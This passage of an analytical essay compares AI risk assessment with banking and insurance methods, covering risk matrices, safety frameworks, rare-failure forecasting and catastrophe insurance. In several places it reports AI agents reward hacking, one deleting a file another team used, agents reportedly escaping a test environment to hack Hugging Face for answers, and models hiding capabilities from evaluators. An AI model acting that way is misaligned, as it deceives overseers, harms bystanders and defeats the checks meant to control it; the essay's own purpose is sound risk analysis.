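The company can use the Delphi technique to estimate a probability. It asks a dozen virologists, security specialists and forecasters how likely it is that, within a year of release, someone will use the model to make a pathogen that kills at least a million people. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser shares the answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two to four rounds. The first answers might range from 0.001% to 2%. One expert writes that the work takes laboratory skill that a chatbot cannot teach, and another points to tests in which the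 model helped novices. By the third round, the range might narrow to 0.05% to 0.5%, with a median of 0.2%.

Koessler and Schuett report that, for near-term forecasts and quantities with a known answer, the technique is usually more accurate than either an average of separate judgements or an unstructured discussion. They found only one study of its long-run accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the US mental health profession whose participants judged 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. Experts are least accurate about unprecedented events, which are what the company is asking about. A narrower range of estimates shows only that the experts now agree, perhaps because they have all read the same arguments.

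The company can then put the 0.2% into a risk matrix. Suppose it calls a yearly chance below 0.1% "very low" and one from 0.1% to 1% "low", and calls any event that kills at least a million people "global". It blocks a release if a global risk has a low likelihood, but only requires a review if the likelihood is very low. At 0.2%, the pathogen risk blocks the release. If an analyst splits this entry into four, for a lone user, a terrorist group, a thief who steals the model and a corrupt employee, each with a 0.05% chance, all four count as very low. The company can then release the model after a review, although the total risk is the same.

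Koessler and Schuett warn of this effect and advise describing all risks at a similar level of detail. VaR has the same fault, as the earlier two-bond example showed.

The categories are also ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A 0.2% chance of a million deaths and a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths fall into the same cell, though the expected number of deaths is 2,000 for the first and 9 million for the second. A company cannot add ratings up either, because two risks at the lowest priority level do not necessarily equal one at the next level.

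Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead of likelihood when likelihood is too uncertain, mainly by how well existing safeguards would work. Like a stress test, this does not require a probability. But the company has to grade its own safeguards, and its staff may be too lenient.

Koessler and Schuett warn that people who use a technique without understanding it may gain a false sense of security, and that an assessment is worthwhile only if its results affect decisions. They also say that the ten techniques on their list are not enough without methods made for AI, such as capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

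### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Whether results affect decisions depends partly on who reports to whom. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) had already proposed that AI companies adopt a structure common in banking. In this structure, the researchers and managers who build a product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both groups and report to the board.

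Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no public sign that the leading developers had internal auditors, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. At UBS, the board needed to hear that a value-at-risk (VaR) near zero did not measure the risk of mortgage CDO tranches.

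Auditors can question capability evaluations on several grounds. As Schuett points out, a company may not test for some abilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests are often the ones who built the model and want to release it. A sufficiently deceptive model could also hide what it can do.

Banks had risk departments and auditors in 2008 too. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, much of the system had become box-ticking, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who took the risks.

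The crisis is weaker evidence against the three lines model than this suggests because, according to Schuett, the model became popular mainly afterwards. The commission's verdict also covers later scandals, but Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The evidence on internal audit alone includes a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but a false sense of security would produce the same result.

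Auditors also need enough technical knowledge to spot a bad evaluation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes co-sourcing, in which a company's own auditors set the plan and bring in outside specialists for particular audits. This would help with expertise but would not give auditors the standing that the commission found missing in banks.

### Risk thresholds

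None of these structures sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries set such limits. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

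AI companies had mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving these thresholds from a risk threshold. A company would set a limit on risk, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

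For instance, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic pathogen attack. It believes that 20 groups will attempt an attack each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success without the model. The model may then add five in a million to each group's chance, and the capability threshold is the level of help that would add that much. If there are really 200 groups, the model may add only 0.5 in a million. No existing test of a model can distinguish between those two levels of help, and intelligence agencies know more than AI companies about how many groups there are.

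Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and for now they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Their best argument for having a risk threshold is that a company that sets its limit in advance can't later declare whatever risk it finds acceptable, although it can still lower its estimate of the risk, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did.

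As one remedy, they suggest asking a different assessor about each step of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that nobody can steer the final figure. This makes manipulation harder but lets errors compound. If five assessors each put their step's probability at half its true value, the combined estimate is 1/32 of its true value.

Their survey also includes a solution to the splitting problem in risk matrices. US rules for rocket launches once limited each of three hazards to 30 in a million, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A limit on the total stays the same however finely an analyst divides the risk. The survey is less helpful on where to set the limit, since the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

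### What company safety frameworks contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

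*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the paper gives their own views, not the institute's. They found that none of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or had a process for estimating that risk. Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards, including the risk from dangers that nobody thought of.

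Their complaint matters because capability evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In a hypothetical case, there is a 10% chance that a new model could seriously help someone make a pathogen. Tests miss this ability one time in five, and when they find it, the safeguards fail one time in twenty. The chance of releasing a dangerous model without effective protection is then 10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 2.4%. Perfect safeguards would lower this only to 2%, because most of the risk comes from tests missing the ability. A framework that lists thresholds and safeguards but does not estimate how often tests fail would leave out the largest part of this risk.

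Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a numerical risk estimate, even if it is a guess, so that others can challenge it. The history of value at risk (VaR) is a reason for caution, but published VaR figures let outsiders count how often losses exceeded them in 2007. A rough estimate with stated assumptions seems better than none, provided no company treats a low figure as permission to go ahead.

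Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

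Anthropic's argument has some force, but Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if companies take their rivals' expected risks into account, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Bank regulators deal with this problem by imposing capital rules on every large bank. Anthropic likewise says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

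The new policy goes further on risk estimates than the versions the MIRI writers criticised. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's notes on the changes. This gives the trust part of the role that internal audit plays for a bank's board.

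The thresholds are still mostly qualitative. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep using filters to block dangerous requests, controlling who may bypass them, and regularly trying to break its own safeguards. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly", and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

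## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to measure AI risk as banks and insurers do

The company frameworks mostly did not estimate numerically how much harm to expect. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to produce such estimates or develop methods that could lead to them. They borrowed from the statistics of extreme losses, disaster insurance and bank capital rules, and each method has a weakness that had already hurt financial firms.

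### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A company might test a model on a few thousand requests before release, while users of a popular model send billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million requests would probably not show up in the test, but would happen thousands of times a day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

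A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get many refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test request, the probability p of a harmful answer. They then look only at the requests with the highest p, since most of the danger usually lies there. Each request gets a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the share of requests scoring above ψ follows a simple rule:

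log(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies the logarithm of the worst request's p by the same factor. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% might begin at a p of 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% at 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these values are −9.21 and −6.91, so the factor is 0.75.

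| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 (forecast) |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests determined the tail, much as ordinary trading days do in the simplest VaR models. The normal curve underestimated the worst request's p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

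The new method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, roughly the difference between one failure a year and one a week. The method did better with more data. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

All these forecasts assume that people will use the model as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when use changes, and they note that attackers may adapt. If somebody publishes a new trick that works half the time, and one request in 10,000 uses it, then 100,000 requests will include about ten such attacks, and about five will succeed. The forecast in the table would have given even the worst request only a 1-in-49 chance of success. VaR failed in the same way in 2007, when markets stopped behaving as they had in the data. Jones and colleagues suggest updating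 the forecast continuously after release, which would help with gradual changes but not with a catastrophe that happens before the forecast is updated.

Later experiments suggest how abrupt a change can be. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company that tested these agents one at a time would have found a low rate of cheating that did not apply to teams.

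The cheating also spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Anyone who treats such failures as independent will underestimate the chance that many happen at once, as LTCM underestimated the chance that many of its trades would lose money together.

### How often and how badly

Forecasting the harm a model will cause takes more than forecasting how often it will misbehave. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash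 scored 62.8%.

These scores do not reflect how much damage each cheat does. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent in the test that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Both are reward hacking, and a score like Gray Swan's would give them equal weight.

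The ranking can therefore mislead, as Lehman Brothers' reassuring count of VaR breaches did in 2007. If one model cheats in 8% of runs and does $100 of damage each time, the average cost is $8 a run. Another model might cheat in only 0.8% of runs, but cause a $10 million loss in one of every thousand cheats and no damage in the rest. Its average cost is $80 a run, although its score is ten times better.

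Small cheats may still be worth counting. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when more is. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high score is therefore a warning, though a low one doesn't show that the possible damage is limited.

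The Reward Hacking in the Wild project's page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, grades 3,607 public complaints about AI agents by severity and classes 121 of them (3.4%) as irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many users did not complain, so the complaints can't be used to calculate how often AI agents cause harm.

### Pricing disasters that have never happened

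Testers can only measure failures they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to widen the range of failures they consider. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts tend to infer future risks only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. For AI, this leaves them with almost nothing to work from.

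Under the proposal, one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who normally decide which risks to accept and at what price, then estimate each story's probability and range of losses. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from each, the total loss is

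X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, and the expected total loss is that rate times the length of the period times the average loss per catastrophe. For example, underwriters might estimate the annual chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1 in 200 and of a $4 trillion pandemic at 1 in 2,000. The cyberattack would then add $0.5 billion a year to the expected loss, and the pandemic $2 billion. An analyst who relied only on AI's record so far would have estimated zero for both.

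The total will rise as more scenarios are added, even if the world has become no more dangerous, and it counts the same harm twice if two scenarios overlap. It also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This is sensible, because writers who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it likely, and they might avoid strange stories if they also had to defend a probability. The underwriters would also have to give each story a probability and could not just reject it, as UBS's staff rejected harsher stress-test assumptions. But they have no record of AI catastrophes either, so their probabilities would be expert guesses, much like those from the Delphi technique.

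A newer proposal would require less of insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the US government to copy for AI an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Once a year the Treasury describes an invented attack in detail, and nearly all the larger insurers must estimate their losses, how much of these they would bear themselves and how much the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a big cloud provider with malware. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses came to more than $240 billion. The wider programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

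The Treasury asks insurers for the losses in a given scenario, not its probability, which makes the exercise closer to a bank stress test than to VaR. This is useful when nobody can estimate the probability. The exercise also draws on many firms, more than 700 in 2017 by one estimate. However, Moody's is developing a tool to help insurers produce their answers. If most insurers use it, their combined answers may contain little more information than a single answer. Many banks similarly relied on the same few credit ratings before 2008.

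Carpenter and colleagues respond to the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, on a scale far beyond any terrorist attack. They argue that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was involved. That seems right for those cases, but it doesn't help insurers estimate the damage from an AI system that escapes human control. They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. But the government pays most of the losses above a certain threshold, so that market's success is weak evidence that private insurers could price the worst cases on their own.

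### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can make a catastrophe more likely, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to avoid it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the paper.

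Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because bystanders can't respond to an injury by taking their business elsewhere. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company owns, making the company what lawyers call judgment-proof. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than $1 billion a year to remove the risk.

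Insurance corrects this only up to the policy limit. With a limit of $50 billion, the insurer's expected loss in the example is $50 million a year, and it would spend little on inspections to avoid that loss. Insurers can also go bankrupt. AIG had sold protection on super-senior CDO slices like those at UBS, and the US government had to rescue it in September 2008. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that its insurance might not cover the scale of harm from AI incidents.

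Trout therefore wants a law that makes the few leading AI developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Insurers competing for business have sometimes set prices too low, and a single mutual would have no competitors. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

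In a mutual insurer, each company would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their accidents. But all the members would want low premiums and easy standards, and they would be judgment-proof (unable to pay) for damages above their combined wealth. Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that this market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed the means to verify risks, which they needed to make customers safer.

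### Buffers that grow with capability

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) goes furthest in copying bank regulation. Macro-prudential rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole, and Mehta proposes similar rules for the AI systems that labs use internally. A government office would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to specialists who can respond. Labs would also have to keep "buffers" of safety measures rather than money, and three metrics would determine the size of these buffers.

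Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is meant to show how far the damage from a misbehaving model could spread:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, adds up the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses. Each hour counts for less if the expert is not independent or has limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

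Mehta illustrates the calculation with an invented research agent called Model X, whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He puts its autonomy at 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools but cannot deploy code by itself. He puts its reach at 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because only about 400 researchers use it but it writes to a system that feeds the lab's products. Multiplying the three numbers gives a central ECAR estimate of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Regulators would use the top of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. A lab that discloses little would get wider ranges, and therefore a larger buffer.

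| Metric | Model X | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Red-team hours, weighted | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Experts spent 1,680 hours testing Model X, but 1,200 of those hours came from the lab's own team and count as only 360. Because Model X falls short on the other two metrics, the lab must limit the model's network access, block it from writing to the product system until an independent audit is done, add no users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

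ECAR gives even less information about the tail than VaR does, because it has no probability attached and does not measure harm. A simple assistant used almost everywhere, with autonomy of 0.15 and reach of 0.70, would have the same ECAR as the central estimate for Model X, an independent agent inside a lab, though their worst failures would have little in common. Errors also multiply, so if all three inputs are off by a factor of two, ECAR can be off by a factor of eight.

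A confined model would have a reach close to zero and therefore a low ECAR, whatever it could do if it escaped. Mehta recognizes this problem and sets a small minimum for the reach of powerful models. With a minimum of 0.01, a fully autonomous model with Model X's training would score 3 × 10²⁴, far below the strictest tier. If it escaped and its reach rose to 1, its score would be 100 times higher. OpenAI's agents were also in a closed test environment before they hacked Hugging Face. UBS's super-senior slices needed little capital for a similar reason.

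### Surges, gaming and the appearance of rigour

Bank regulators can raise capital requirements when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to guide similar adjustments for AI. It would track the growth rate of the leading labs' total ECAR, results on standard agent tests, and any model that crosses a danger threshold. Requirements would tighten in a surge and relax in calmer periods, though officials would make the final decision.

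Total ECAR, the index's main component, scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader, so neither score changes if every lab's systems become twice as autonomous and twice as widely used. Total ECAR would then rise only with computing power and would not reflect the build-up that the index is meant to detect, though the agent tests might. A better safeguard is Mehta's plan to watch for shared weaknesses, such as an attack that works on two labs' systems. No lab can easily see these by itself, just as no hedge fund in 1998 could see how many others held its trades.

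Labs would have a strong incentive to game the metrics, and Mehta adapts a Basel rule to counter this. The latest Basel standards gradually introduce a minimum for banks that calculate their own risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend. Once fully in force, the minimum is 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula, so a bank whose own model gives $50 billion when the formula gives $100 billion would have to use $72.5 billion. For AI, standard tables would set minimum values for autonomy and reach. Labs would publish their own ECAR next to the standard one, outside auditors could check both, and false reports would bring penalties.

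These safeguards suit ECAR better than they suit the red-team hours. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, which a team of ten from the lab's own staff could make up in less than four weeks, with about 1,370 hours of work. Mehta would give less credit for repeating old tests, but the metric still measures the testers' effort, not their findings. A lab that knows the robustness test can train its model to pass it, the same problem that divided the Federal Reserve over its stress tests.

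The strongest objection to Mehta's scheme, which he raises himself, is that it could copy the look of bank regulation without the conditions that make it work, and so create false assurance. His metrics are estimates based on other estimates, AI may change too fast for regulators to judge it well, and the US agency he has in mind is not inclined to enforce anything. He replies that he is copying what Basel's tools do, not their form, and that pilot exercises would calibrate the metrics and could prove them wrong.

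The reply is only partly convincing. The exercises he describes would simulate events such as the theft of a model and measure how quickly people respond and how well they report. This would test the reporting system, but not whether models with a high ECAR do more harm. Only a record of real incidents could show that, and the scheme is meant to prevent the most important ones.

### Where AI differs from banking

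The biggest difference between AI risk and the risks that banks and insurers usually measure is that AI has no record of catastrophic losses. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the loss data that insurers lack. The database would help insurers price ordinary accidents, but it would help much less with catastrophes, which may happen in ways that no small accident has.

Labs also lack a market price for their risk. A bank's trading partners constantly adjust the terms they offer it, and the bank can sell part of a position to learn what the position is worth. A lab cannot sell part of its catastrophic risk. The closest equivalent, which some writers have suggested for AI, would be a catastrophe bond. Its investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think the disaster is. Such bonds might work for a large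 cyberattack, but nobody could collect on a bond against human extinction, so its price would not show how likely investors think extinction is.

AI also changes faster. Lending booms build up over years, while Mehta expects AI capabilities to change in weeks or quarters. By early December 2026 the US had not adopted expected shortfall, more than a decade after the Basel Committee proposed it. If a rule for AI labs took that long to adopt, it would apply to models that did not exist when regulators wrote it.

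When a bank's defences fail, a central bank can stop a run by lending it money. Nothing comparable can recall a pathogen or a model that has copied itself across the internet, so AI regulators would have to rely far more on prevention.

Finally, a bank's capital buffer protects its depositors and other creditors. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people with no connection to the AI company, and money could not undo the harm. A $100 billion buffer would come to only $10,000 for each death in a pandemic that killed 10 million people.
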